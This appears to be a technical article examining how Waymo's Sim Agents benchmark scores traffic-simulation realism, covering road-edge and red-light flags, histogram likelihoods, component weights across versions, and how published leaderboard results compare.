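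An open line has no neighbouring segment at its end, so the code in effect extends the last segment. If a mapped kerb stops and a car's corner is 3 metres past the end and 1 metre to the right, the code treats the corner as 3.2 metres off the road, unless another edge is nearer. The corner may be on a side street whose kerbs are further away.

Missing edge lines cause the opposite error, so a car that has left the road can be counted as on it. *SceneFactory* (2026), which describes a simulator built on Waymo's maps, reports scenes with no edge line where there is clearly a kerb or barrier. If the map of a 12-metre-wide road lacks the right-hand kerb, a car that drives 5 metres into the park on that side has its left side about 15 metres from the nearest mapped edge. It is also on the correct side of that edge, so it counts as well inside the road. Montali and colleagues exclude the nine test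 scenes that have no map.

Medians have edge lines too. py123d, a software library that follows Waymo's specification, distinguishes median edges from outer boundaries, which have no traffic on the other side. The distance code receives only the points of each line, not its type, so it treats both alike. A car crossing a median counts as off the road while a corner is over the median, then as on the road again once it reaches the far side, even if it is now facing oncoming traffic. The evaluator checks positions every tenth of a second, so a car crossing a 30-centimetre median squarely at 10 m/s moves 1 metre between checks and may never have a corner over the median during one.

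### Bridges, and two corrections

Seen from above, the edge of a bridge can be the nearest edge to a car on the road underneath. For example, a car about to pass under a bridge might be 6 metres from its own kerb, while the bridge's edge is 0.5 metres ahead of the car's front corner on the flat map and 5 metres above it. If the code chose the bridge's edge, it would classify the car as off the road, because the car is outside that edge.

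| How the nearest edge is chosen | Own kerb | Bridge edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat distance | 6.0 m | 0.5 m | off the road by 0.5 m |
| Distance in three dimensions | 6.0 m | 5.02 m | off the road by 0.5 m |
| Three dimensions, heights multiplied by 3 | 6.0 m | 15.01 m | on the road, 6.0 m from the edge |

The code uses the method in the last row. It multiplies height differences by three when choosing the segment, then returns the horizontal distance to it. This can still fail if the car's own kerb is more than 15 metres away, for example in a very wide junction or where the map lacks the kerb. The result also depends on the height that the entrant uploads and on the heights in the map, some of which Waymo has had to adjust.

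Waymo has corrected the off-road calculation twice, so off-road scores, like collision scores, come from three versions of the code. The first correction, in December 2023, also changed the collision scores. In March 2024, Waymo announced better off-road detection for "edge cases with over-passes". That change is probably the multiplication by three, since a comment in the code gives overpasses as its purpose.

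### Normal behaviour that looks like a departure

Drivers often leave the road for good reason, such as to turn into a car park or driveway. *SceneFactory* notes that Waymo's dataset labels car-park entrances as road edges, so a recorded car that uses one must cross an edge line. *GPUDrive* (2024), another simulator that uses this data, found that about 2% of its agents could not reach their destinations because of labels like these, and it replays the recordings for those agents instead. Waymo added driveway entrances to the dataset in March 2023, but the distance code uses only the edge lines, so the driveway labels don't affect the measured distance.

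Maps from other sources have similar gaps. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, one vehicle starts in a car park or access area that is missing from the map. The learned driver heads for the road, then leaves it because its destination is also off the map.

Some false departures come from errors in the recorded tracks rather than the map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked the validation scenes by hand in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* and found a false contact between a recorded vehicle and the road boundary in about 6% of them.

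Waymo restricts time-to-collision and the red-light flag to vehicles, but it states no such restriction for the off-road flag, which is nearly useless for pedestrians. A pedestrian who starts on the pavement is off the road at the first simulated step, so the flag has the same value whether they stay there or walk into traffic. The comparison with the recording is still correct, since a real pedestrian on the pavement is also off the road.

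### When is a parked car off the road?

Parked cars are the hardest to label because they stand right beside the road edge. With the threshold at zero, a car whose corner is 5 centimetres over the mapped kerb counts as off the road, while the car parked behind it, 5 centimetres inside the kerb, counts as on it. The drivers behaved the same way, and the 10-centimetre difference is smaller than the likely error in the bounding box or the map. Fauth shows that parked cars in the recordings are labelled inconsistently for this reason.

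Fauth proposes using movement as well as position. A vehicle that stays still and is close enough to the road edge would count as off-road, even if all four corners are on the road side of the line. Cars parked along a kerb would then all have the same label, and so would cars in car parks.

The risk is that a motionless vehicle may not be parked. A scene lasts nine seconds, which is shorter than many red lights, so a waiting car can stay still throughout. Fauth therefore keeps the margin small. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.75 metres from the kerb, so with a margin of 0.5 metres it would not be treated as parked. But a car that stopped 0.4 metres from the kerb would be treated as parked, and a bus at a bus stop almost always would be too.

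For kerbside parking, the proposal still seems better than the present rule, under which a few centimetres decide the label. Waymo could reduce the risk by exempting vehicles waiting at a red signal, since the evaluator already has the signals, but this would not help with vehicles queued behind a delivery van. Fauth adds that the test recordings would also need the new labels, or the score would keep rewarding models for reproducing the old ones.

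### Red lights

Waymo's traffic light violation metric is a yes-or-no flag for whether a vehicle passed a red light. Like the off-road flag, it has one value per agent for the whole rollout. It covers a case that other metrics can miss, because a car that drives through a red light at a quiet junction can have a normal speed, a safe distance from other road users and a correct position on the road.

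Drivers in most of the United States, where Waymo recorded the data, may turn right on red after stopping, but Waymo's definition of a violation makes no exception for this. If the recorded driver made such a turn, it is fair to expect a simulator to reproduce it in a reasonable share of its rollouts, but the turn should not be called a violation.

A model may also not know the state of the light. In Fauth's summary of the task, the inputs include only the first 11 steps of the signals. If a light is green at the last of those steps and turns red three seconds later, a simulated car that arrives after five seconds has to guess the light's state. If the evaluator compares the car with the recorded signal, a sensible guess can still count as running a red light.

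The flag also misses drivers who fail to move when the light turns green. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* uses a signal measurement that covers both faults. It reports the share of scenes with a violation rather than the share of agents, because most agents in a scene are nowhere near a traffic light and would dilute the rate. Waymo computes its flag for each agent, so it has this weakness.

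Fauth tested rule-based IDM cars on 430 validation scenes from Waymo's scenario generation challenge, a related benchmark that applies the same measurements but also requires entrants to place the agents. Making the cars obey traffic lights raised the map score from 0.530 to 0.553 and the overall score from 0.599 to 0.609. Part of the gain may have come from map measurements other than the traffic-light one, because cars that stop at lights also end up in different places.

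### The wrong side of the road

Neither the distance to the road edge nor the off-road flag shows whether a vehicle is in the correct lane. On a two-way street 7 metres wide with no median, a car 2 metres wide is 0.75 metres from the nearest kerb whether it is in the middle of its own lane or the oncoming one. In both cases its signed distance to the road edge is −0.75 metres and it is not flagged as off-road. If there is no oncoming traffic, the interaction measurements may not register the mistake either.

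Several other evaluations check for lane, route or direction errors separately from leaving the road. The older CARLA benchmark counts how often the vehicle enters the other lane. Waymax, by Gulino, Fu and colleagues, flags a vehicle as off-route when it is too far from its intended path or closer to a wrong one, a check that requires the vehicle's intended route. The Autoware Foundation documents a driving score called EPDMS, which separately scores staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction, obeying traffic lights and keeping to a lane.

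Driving in the wrong direction is a separate problem from leaving the road. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model VBD left the road less often than the model CTG (1.03% of cases compared with 2.95%) but had more driving-direction violations (2.35% compared with 2.10%). The recorded drives had a violation rate of 0.80%, so direction results need to be compared with real traffic, like the other measurements. Drivers cross into the oncoming lane to get round a parked van, and lanes overlap inside junctions, where it's not always clear which one a car is following. Waymo's maps already include lane centres, so the benchmark could add a direction measurement without new data.

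## How do the measurements become one realism score?

For each agent it scores, Waymo's evaluator has ten measurements from the recorded drive and the same ten from each of the 32 rollouts. The realism score estimates how probable the recorded values were, given the rollouts. The appendix of *SceneDiffuser* (2024), a paper by Waymo researchers about a traffic model, explains the arithmetic most clearly.

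### One agent, one measurement

Take the speed of a single car. The evaluator works through five steps:

1. Pool the car's simulated speeds from all 32 rollouts and all 80 steps, which gives 2,560 values.
2. Sort them into a histogram with ten bins, each 2.5 m/s wide.
3. Add a small number, the pseudocount, to the count in each bin and divide by the new total, so that each bin has a probability.
4. For each recorded step, look up the probability of the bin that contains the recorded speed.
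5. Average the logarithms of these probabilities over time, and take the exponential of the average.

In symbols,

$$p(b)=\frac{n(b)+\varepsilon}{\sum_{b'}\big(n(b')+\varepsilon\big)},\qquad m=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t\in V}\ln p(b_t)\Big),$$

where $n(b)$ is the number of simulated values in bin $b$, $\varepsilon$ the pseudocount, $b_t$ the bin of the recorded value at step $t$, and $V$ the set of steps at which the recording has a valid track.

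Suppose the recorded car drives at 11 m/s for 60 steps and at 9 m/s for 20. Of the 2,560 simulated speeds, 80% lie between 10 and 12.5 m/s, 15% between 7.5 and 10 m/s, and the rest between 5 and 7.5 m/s. The score is

$$\exp(0.75\ln 0.80+0.25\ln 0.15)\approx 0.53.$$

Without a pseudocount, a single recorded value in an empty bin would have a probability of zero and reduce the whole score to zero. Montali and colleagues set the pseudocount to 0.1 and call the method Laplace smoothing, which normally adds the same amount to every bin. Cornelisse says the pseudocount is added only to empty bins. Both versions give nearly the same result, because 0.1 is negligible in a bin that already holds hundreds of values.

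An empty bin still lowers the score sharply. With ten bins, its probability is 0.1/2,561, or about 0.00004. If the recorded car spends 8 of its 80 steps in a bin that no rollout reached, its speed score can't exceed 0.36, however well the other 72 steps match. A pseudocount of 0.001 would lower that limit to 0.23. Entrants therefore gain by letting a few rollouts do something unusual, since even a handful of values in a bin avoids most of the penalty.

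The pooling in the first step discards all timing. A separate histogram for each time step, built from 32 values, would keep it, but then a simulated car would have to brake at the same moment as the recorded one, and Montali and colleagues wanted to allow more freedom than that. The published results show that the evaluator pools, although Waymo's challenge page describes the comparison as made "at each step for each object". A copy of the recorded drives, repeated 32 times, scored only 0.561 for speed in 2023. With a separate ten-bin histogram for each time step, it would have scored about 0.97, short of 1 only because of the pseudocount.

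### From agents to a total

The evaluator averages each component score over the agents in a scene, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and averages over all scenes:

$$\text{realism score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}w_j\,\frac{1}{A_i}\sum_{a=1}^{A_i}m_{i,a,j}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenes, $A_i$ the number of scored agents in scene $i$, and $w_j$ the weight of measurement $j$. Fauth puts $A_i$ at roughly 2 to 15. Every scene counts equally, so an agent in a scene with 2 scored agents has 7.5 times the influence of an agent in a scene with 15.

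The formulas given by Montali and colleagues, Fauth, and *SceneDiffuser* also divide the total by the number of measurements. This must be a mistake. The weights already add up to 1, so dividing again by ten would cap the score at 0.1, and the published scores are far higher.

The table gives the 2025 settings as Fauth reports them, with the turning ranges converted from radians to degrees. The bin widths are based on the assumption that all bins in a range are equally wide. The 2023 weights come from that year's published results.

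| Measurement | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2025 | Bins | Range | Bin width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear speed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 to 25 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Linear acceleration | 0.09 | 0.05 | 11 | −12 to 12 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| Angular speed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 11 | −36 to 36°/s | 6.5°/s |
| Angular acceleration | 0.09 | 0.05 | 11 | −180 to 180°/s² | 33°/s² |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 | −5 to 40 m | 4.5 m |
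| Collision | 0.18 | 0.25 | 2 | yes or no | – |
| Time-to-collision | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 to 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.05 | 10 | −20 to 40 m | 6 m |
| Road departure | 0.18 | 0.25 | 2 | yes or no | – |
| Red-light running | – | 0.05 | 2 | yes or no | – |

Waymo keeps the official weights in a configuration file, but the published results are enough to check Fauth's figures. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* lists the same ten weights and gives every component score for eight models. For the paper's own model, the four kinematic scores add up to 1.9774, and the total is

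$$0.05\times1.9774+0.10\,(0.3917+0.8303)+0.25\,(0.9709+0.9554)+0.05\,(0.6820+0.9817)\approx 0.7858,$$

which is the published figure. Six of the other seven totals also agree to within 0.0001. The exception, comBOT, is off by 0.0009, and a misprint in its red-light score would explain that.

In the 2023 weights, collisions and road departures count double. The copy of the recorded drives has a published score of 0.722, which fits weights of 0.18 for those two measurements and 0.09 for each of the others, adding up to 0.99. Weights of 2/11 and 1/11, which add up to exactly 1, would have given it a score of 0.729.

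The 2025 weights raise the combined share of the two safety flags, collisions and road departures, from 36% of the total to 50%, and cut the share of the four kinematic measurements from 36% to 20%. Cornelisse calls the weighting arbitrary and objects that rare failures now count for more than ordinary driving in a score meant to measure how closely agents resemble people. Promoting safety is a sensible goal for a simulator, but it isn't the same as matching the real distribution of traffic, and the weight of 0.25 on each flag doesn't follow from any statistical argument. Waymo publishes all the component scores, so researchers can apply their own weights.

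### Why a perfect copy scores below 1

An exact copy of the recorded car still gets a speed score below 1 if the car changed speed. Suppose the car spends half its time in one speed bin and half in another. The copy's pooled histogram then gives each bin a probability of 0.5, so every recorded value has a likelihood of 0.5 and the score is 0.5.

No other set of rollouts can do better for that car. The average logarithm is highest when the simulated values are spread over the bins in the same proportions as the recorded ones. If $s_b$ is the share of recorded steps in bin $b$, the highest possible score, leaving the pseudocount aside, is

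$$m_{\max}=\exp\Big(\sum_b s_b\ln s_b\Big).$$

This ceiling depends on how the recorded car happened to drive.

| Recorded car, over eight seconds | Share of time in each speed bin | Highest possible speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Cruises at 11 m/s | 1 | 1.00 |
| Waits six seconds at a light, then accelerates steadily to 5 m/s | 7/8, 1/8 | 0.69 |
| Drives at 6 m/s for half the time and 11 m/s for the other half | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 |
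| Accelerates steadily from 0 to 10 m/s | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.25 |

A scene full of parked cars therefore has a higher ceiling than a busy roundabout, so the ceiling for the total depends on which scenes are chosen. Cornelisse measured 0.820 for a copy on scenes without recorded collisions or road departures. Emerge Lab reports 0.832 on its selection of 229 such scenes and 0.833 on a larger set of validation scenes.

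Cornelisse argues that the score has no natural upper bound, which is true in the sense that the maximum varies between scenes. But anyone with the recordings can calculate the maximum for a particular set by scoring a copy of them, and Cornelisse recommends dividing by that value to make scores easier to interpret. Cornelisse also doubts that the score always stays between 0 and 1, but it seems to, because the evaluator uses the probability of a bin, which can't exceed 1.

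Even a perfect simulator would score below the copy, because it can't predict which of several plausible futures took place. If half of all drivers on a street travel at a constant 6 m/s and half at a constant 11 m/s, the copy scores 1 for speed, while a simulator with exactly that mixture scores 0.5. Montali and colleagues call the copy's 0.722 a practical upper bound, since the copy requires access to the test recordings. An entry's gap to this bound therefore reflects both unrealistic driving and uncertainty that no model could remove.

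### Collisions, departures and red lights

The three yes-or-no measurements have one value per rollout, so the histogram has two bins and 32 values instead of 2,560.

If the recorded agent didn't collide and $k$ of its 32 simulated versions did, its collision score is

$$m=\frac{32-k+\varepsilon}{32+2\varepsilon}\approx\frac{32-k}{32}.$$

If the recorded agent did not collide, a simulated agent that collides in 4 of 32 simulations scores 0.875, and one that collides in 16 scores 0.5. If the recorded agent did collide, the score is about $k/32$, where $k$ is the number of simulations with a collision, so an agent that never collides in simulation scores close to zero.

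The pseudocount for these flags must be smaller than 0.1, because with 0.1 a perfect copy would score 32.1/32.2, or 0.997, but the copy's published 2023 scores for collisions and road departures were both 1.000. Cornelisse's code for PufferDrive uses 0.001 for flags, which gives 1.000 after rounding.

If every agent collided in one more of its 32 rollouts, the collision score would fall by 1/32 and the total by about 0.008. If every agent collided in all 32, the total would fall by 0.25, which matches the drop Cornelisse measured after adding a collision to every rollout of a copy.

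Thirty-two rollouts are too few to show a small risk. An agent with a 1% chance of colliding in each rollout has a 72% chance of not colliding in any of them. Waymo can distinguish a 1% collision rate from a 2% rate only because it averages over tens of thousands of scenes.

### What the bins hide

The bins for distance to the nearest object are 4.5 metres wide and start at −5 metres, so the second runs from −0.5 to 4 metres. A car that overlaps another by 40 centimetres is in the same bin as one that stopped 3 metres short, while an overlap of 1.5 metres falls in the bin below. The distance measurement can therefore separate a serious crash from a near miss, but the evaluator depends on the collision flag to tell a scrape from ordinary queueing.

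The fourth bin for distance to the road edge runs from −2 to 4 metres, where negative values are on the road. A car 75 centimetres inside the kerb, which is normal in the middle of the outer lane, shares this bin with a car 3 metres out on the grass. Two-thirds of the histogram's full range is off the road, and all positions on the road fall into the first four bins.

A small difference can change the likelihood a lot if it crosses a bin edge. Suppose the simulated cars in a queue always stop between 3.5 and 3.9 metres from the car ahead. A recorded gap of 3.95 metres then has a likelihood of almost 1, but a gap of 4.05 metres falls into an empty bin and has a likelihood of about 0.00004. Cornelisse shows such jumps in the distances from the recorded drives but doesn't measure how much they affect the total. The jumps must be smaller in typical scenes, because simulated distances usually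 spread over several bins, and some jumps will cancel out when Waymo averages over many agents.

Kernel density estimation would remove the jumps by spreading each simulated value over its neighbourhood. Montali and colleagues built their measure on earlier work that relied on this method, and Waymo's page mentions the method as an alternative to a histogram. Its drawback is that someone has to choose how far to spread each value.

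Wide bins can keep small measurement errors from affecting the score. Position errors can make a parked car appear to move at 0.9 m/s, but that speed is still in the first bin. The two signed families, acceleration and turning, have an odd number of bins, so zero lies in the middle of one, and slight noise around a steady speed or a straight course stays in that bin.

Narrower bins would also make the estimates less reliable, because each would hold fewer values. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, worked out how much a component score varies by chance from one set of rollouts to another. With $N$ rollouts of $T$ steps, they get

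$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln m)\approx\frac{\kappa-1}{NT},\qquad \kappa=\sum_b\frac{s_b^2}{q_b},$$

where $q_b$ is the simulator's probability for bin $b$. The quantity $\kappa$ is 1 when the simulator matches the recorded shares and grows as the two diverge, especially where the recording often visits a bin that the simulator rarely does.

Suppose the recorded car spends 10% of its time in a bin to which the simulator gives only 1%, with the rest in one other bin. Then $\kappa$ is about 1.82, and with 32 rollouts of 80 steps the score has a random error of about 2%. This assumes that the 80 steps are independent, which Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge is a deliberate simplification. A car's speed hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so the 80 values carry far less information than 80 independent ones. If each rollout counted as only one observation, the error would be about 16%. The actual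 error is somewhere in between. Such errors matter when evaluating one scene, but much less in a ranking based on 44,520 scenes.

### Where the logarithms stop

The result depends on whether we average the likelihoods or their logarithms. Suppose a recorded car has a likelihood of 0.5 at one step and 0.005 at another. Averaging the logarithms and then taking the exponential gives √(0.5 × 0.005) = 0.05, while averaging the likelihoods directly gives about 0.25. If the second likelihood fell to 0.00005, the first method would give 0.005, but the second would still give about 0.25. Direct averaging therefore barely registers a recorded value to which the simulator assigns almost no probability.

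Published descriptions of the score disagree about when to average and when to take the exponential. Montali and colleagues, Fauth, and *SceneDiffuser* all average logarithms over time for each agent. Fauth and *SceneDiffuser* also state the next step, a direct average of the results over agents. Cornelisse's summary takes the exponential first, then averages over both time and agents. Ahmadi and colleagues write the score as a single average of logarithms over all agents and steps. They also give 20 bins for every measurement. If two agents score 0.5 and 0.005, Waymo's method gives the scene 0.25, while the formula of Ahmadi and colleagues gives 0.05. Anyone who recomputes the score from a paper should first check the result against a published one.

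The ideal formula averages logarithms over all scenes, and the simulator with the true probabilities gets the best result. Waymo averages logarithms only over time and then averages plain likelihoods, which favours simulators that always do the most common thing.

Suppose 30% of drivers who pass a certain car park turn into it, crossing the mapped road edge. In one simulator, 30% of rollouts turn in, while in another none do.

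| Simulator | Average likelihood of the recorded flag | Exponential of the average logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in 30% of the time, like real drivers | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Never turns in | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 | 0.04 |

By the average of logarithms, the realistic simulator wins easily. By Waymo's method, it loses to the simulator that gets 30% of drivers wrong.

The same applies to crashes. If 1% of real drivers in some situation collide, a simulator with that rate has an expected collision score of 0.9802, and one with no crashes scores 0.99. Collisions have a weight of 0.25, so having no crashes raises the total by about 0.0025. The formula therefore rewards entrants for filtering out collisions, a practice that Montali and colleagues, who designed it, object to.

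Averaging plain likelihoods protects the score from errors in the recordings. A good simulator gives a false collision in a recorded track a likelihood near zero, so a few such tracks would dominate an average of logarithms. The recordings do contain false collisions, which is a strong practical reason to average plain likelihoods, although Montali and colleagues don't give it. The incentive to avoid unusual behaviour is also weaker for speeds and distances than for flags, because each agent's score for speeds and distances is still an average of logarithms over time. Rollouts that miss a bin the recorded car visited therefore score much lower.

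### Which scores can be compared

Waymo has published four versions of the score, and two totals are comparable only if they come from the same one.

| Version | Period | Changes from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | March to December 2023 | – |
| V1 | from December 2023 | corrected collision and road-departure calculations |
| 2024 | from March 2024 | smoother speed and acceleration, rounded vehicles, better handling of overpasses, new histogram bins |
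| 2025 | 2025 challenge | red-light component, time-to-collision for vehicles only |

Waymo's announcements for 2024 and 2025 list the changes in the table without mentioning weights, although these also changed between 2023 and 2025.

Changing the weights alone can raise a score substantially. Applying the 2025 weights to the 2023 component scores of the copied drives, with full marks for red lights, raises their total from 0.722 to 0.82. The 2023 winner's total rises from 0.645 to 0.73 under the 2025 weights if the red-light component is left out and the other weights are scaled up to add to 1. Most of the apparent progress since 2023 might therefore come from the new weights, and a researcher would have to run the old models through the new evaluator to check. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* does this for one older model, SMART, and marks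 the rerun scores.

Comparing scores from other software requires the same care. The totals that Emerge Lab publishes for PufferDrive leave out red lights and are consistent with group weights of 0.20 for kinematics, 0.45 for interaction and 0.30 for the map, rescaled to add to 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a realism score of about 0.765, but it uses nine components, the doubled weights of 2023, and scenes from nuPlan instead of Waymo's dataset. That score is useful for comparing systems within the paper, but it can't be meaningfully compared with scores on the 2025 leaderboard.

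Waymo's scenario generation challenge uses the same ten measurements differently. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page, the evaluator builds one distribution for all the agents in a scene, because a generated car has no particular recorded car to match. Suppose a scene contains two cars, one driving at a constant 6 m/s and the other at a constant 11 m/s. A perfect copy of the scene gets a speed score of 1 in the Sim Agents challenge, where each car has its own histogram, but 0.5 in the scenario generation challenge, where the two cars share one.

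## How well does the score separate good agents from bad ones?

A simple test of a score is to apply it to agents whose quality is known. Montali and colleagues included several in their 2023 results. The random agent, which gives every road user a new position and heading near one point at every step, scored 0.155. The constant-velocity agent, which continues in a straight line at its last recorded speed, scored 0.287. The best entry, MVTE, scored 0.645, and the copy of the recorded drives scored 0.722.

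That is the right order, but a crude score could also have put these four in order. The component scores tell us more.

| Measurement | Random agent | Constant velocity | Best entry | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear speed | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.445 | 0.561 |
| Linear acceleration | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.222 | 0.330 |
| Angular speed | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.535 | 0.563 |
| Angular acceleration | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
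| Distance to nearest object | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.383 | 0.485 |
| Collision | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.178 | 0.454 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Road departure | 0.287 | 0.455 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

The collision score spans the whole range from 0 to 1. The time-to-collision score spans only 0.147, so with its 2023 weight of 0.09, the difference between teleporting cars and a perfect copy adds 0.013 to the total. The time-to-collision score also barely distinguishes the random agent from the constant-velocity agent.

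Even the copy scores only 0.330 on linear acceleration, because the evaluator pools each agent's values over time. The best entry could therefore add at most 0.01 to its total score by matching the copy on this metric. For angular acceleration, the gain would be less than 0.001, since the best entry already scores 0.481 out of a possible 0.489.

The two turning measurements wrongly rank the random agent above the constant-velocity agent. The constant-velocity agent never turns, so all its values fall in one histogram bin, and any recorded steering outside that bin gets almost no probability. The random agent's heading changes erratically, so its values probably cover more bins and it scores higher.

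### Which measurements decide the ranking

Multiplying each difference by its weight shows where a gap between two agents comes from. The table does this for three gaps in the 2023 results. JointMultiPath++ generates all eight seconds at once, and MTR+++ replans every two seconds.

| Gap | Size | Four kinematic measurements | Both distances and time-to-collision | Collision and road departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
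| Random agent to copy | 0.567 | 27% | 19% | 54% |
| JointMultiPath++ to MVTE | 0.112 | 4% | 7% | 89% |
| MTR+++ to MVTE | 0.037 | 59% | 20% | 22% |

The two safety flags separate bad agents from decent ones, partly because they count double and partly because they have the widest ranges. JointMultiPath++ moves almost as realistically as the winner and has a slightly higher acceleration score, but its collision score is only 0.567.

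When two entries both mostly avoid crashes, their ranking depends on other measurements. Linear acceleration accounts for 28% of the gap between MTR+++ and MVTE. MTR+++ scores 0.107 on it, perhaps because a car's speed jumps where one plan ends and the next begins. The two entries that never replan, JointMultiPath++ and CAD, have no such transitions and score 0.230 and 0.253.

Under the 2025 weights, kinematic metrics would account for 39% of the gap between MTR+++ and MVTE instead of 59%, and the flags would account for 36% instead of 22%. The weights therefore affect which metrics leading teams have most reason to improve.

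CNeVA, a simulator that lets users make individual drivers more or less cautious, shows the same pattern (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*). It scores 0.7145 on the 2025 version, 0.071 below SMART-R1, a leading model. Their kinematic group scores are close, at 0.4732 and 0.4940, and about 94% of the gap comes from the interaction and map groups. In the researchers' own tests, CNeVA's agents left the road up to 1.9 times as often as the recorded ones by the eighth second.

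### The same model, replanning more often

Montali and colleagues also tested one model, Wayformer, at two replanning rates. Wayformer predicts where road users will go, and it was trained on recorded histories, so it never had to predict from the results of its own errors. In all 32 rollouts, each agent used the model's most likely prediction as its plan. When the agents replanned twice a second, the score was 0.575. When they replanned ten times a second, as the benchmark's rules require, it fell to 0.338, a drop of 41%.

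| Measurement | Replanning twice a second | Replanning ten times a second |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.870 | 0.449 |
| Road departure | 0.866 | 0.305 |
| Linear acceleration | 0.098 | 0.144 |
| Average displacement error | 2.50 m | 6.82 m |

The likely cause is accumulated error. Each new plan starts from a position that the model itself produced, slightly unlike anything in its training data, and the next plan starts from a position that is further off. Over eight seconds, an agent that replans twice a second replans 16 times, and one that replans at every step does so 80 times. By the end, the agent that replans at every step leaves the road more often than the constant-velocity agent.

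The score detects a real breakdown, and three quarters of the drop comes from the two flags. However, it also gives entrants a reason to break the rules, because an agent that replans every half-second scores far higher. Such an agent can't respond to anything that happens between plans, which makes it less useful for testing driving software.

The winning model, MVTE, is the best evidence that the score does not penalise frequent replanning as such. It plans a second ahead but carries out only the first tenth of a second before replanning. MVTE was trained in closed loop, where it had to recover from its own errors, so slow replanning is a workaround for models trained another way.

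### How much variety is worth

Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied Wayformer rollouts scored 11% better than 32 identical ones, and concluded that their measure rewards diversity. In their results table, the gain is larger for the version that replans ten times a second, at about 25%, from 0.338 to 0.421.

Most of that larger gain can't be a direct result of more varied rollouts. Collisions and road departures account for 63% of it. An agent's collision score is the share of its rollouts that agree with the recording, so spreading the same number of crashes over different rollouts leaves the average unchanged. The varied plans must have led to fewer crashes and departures than the single most likely plan. The other 37% comes from measurements where reaching more bins directly raises the score.

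### Bounds on cleaned recordings

Cornelisse repeated the comparison between a copy of the recorded driving and a random policy, using scenes without recorded collisions or road departures. The copy scored 0.820 and the random policy 0.454, compared with 0.722 and 0.155 in 2023.

The new weights explain the copy's rise almost completely, since they take its 2023 component scores to about 0.82.

The 2025 weights explain little of the random agent's rise, since its 2023 component scores give only about 0.17 under them, leaving out the red-light component. The main reason is probably that the two random agents behave differently. In Montali and colleagues' version, all the agents collide. Cornelisse's random policy ends up an average of about 27 metres from the recorded positions, compared with 51 metres for the 2023 agent, which suggests that its cars start where the recorded cars were and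 then drive at random. Many would hit nothing within eight seconds. The evaluator had also changed by then.

The score for random driving is therefore not a fixed zero point for the scale. By Cornelisse's figures, the gap between random driving and a perfect copy is 0.366, compared with 0.567 in 2023, so a gain of 0.01 covers 2.7% of the gap instead of 1.8%.

### Where rule-based traffic stands

Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, tested the rule-based simulator SUMO on the benchmark. Liang wrote software to convert Waymo's maps into SUMO's road networks, estimated the missing traffic signals and slightly varied driver traits such as reaction time and preferred gap. Extra rules kept parked cars in place, because SUMO would otherwise have driven them away. SUMO scored as follows on the 2024 version.

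| Model | Total | Kinematic | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (8 million parameters) | 0.7511 | 0.4445 | 0.8053 | 0.8571 |
| MVTE | 0.7302 | 0.4503 | 0.7706 | 0.8381 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.6988 | 0.4304 | 0.7114 | 0.8360 |
| SUMO (under 100 parameters) | 0.6532 | 0.3294 | 0.7153 | 0.7585 |

Liang points out that SUMO reaches 86.9% of the best model's score with about 0.001% of its parameters. That percentage overstates SUMO's performance, because even an agent that drives straight on at constant speed scores 0.3985 in the table published by Lu and colleagues. SUMO closes roughly 70% of the gap between that agent and SMART. It is weakest on movement, but it slightly outscores TrafficBots V1.5, a learned model, on interaction.

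Liang then ran three of the simulators for 60 seconds instead of eight. TrafficBots V1.5 had a collision rate of 25% and an off-road rate of 15%. SUMO's rates were 0.47% and 0.73%, and SMART's were 0.35% and 2.06%. TrafficBots V1.5 scores 0.046 more than SUMO over eight seconds, but most developers would choose SUMO for a minute-long test. Low crash rates don't guarantee realism, and some of SUMO's safety must come from vehicles that Liang's extra rules hold still. Still, the result suggests that a ranking over eight seconds can be a poor guide to longer simulations.

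Agents that learn to drive mainly by practising against copies of themselves also score below the imitators. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), such agents scored 0.68 without human data and 0.725 when training also kept their behaviour close to a small amount of it. A fine-tuned version of SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, scored 0.755 even though it crashed more often and completed fewer of its trips. The score is meant to measure resemblance to human drivers, so the higher-scoring agent is not necessarily the more capable driver.

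### The top of the leaderboard

In August 2026, Waymo's challenge page still used the 2025 version and mentioned no later edition. Waymo also directs new entrants there from its page for the corrected 2023 leaderboard. Each team may submit to the test set three times every 30 days.

The best published scores are close together. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 and ranked first when its developers submitted it, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. In May 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues reported 0.7867 for their own model, RLFTSim, ahead of TrajTok (0.7861), the fine-tuned SMART model CAT-K (0.7856) and UniMM (0.7839).

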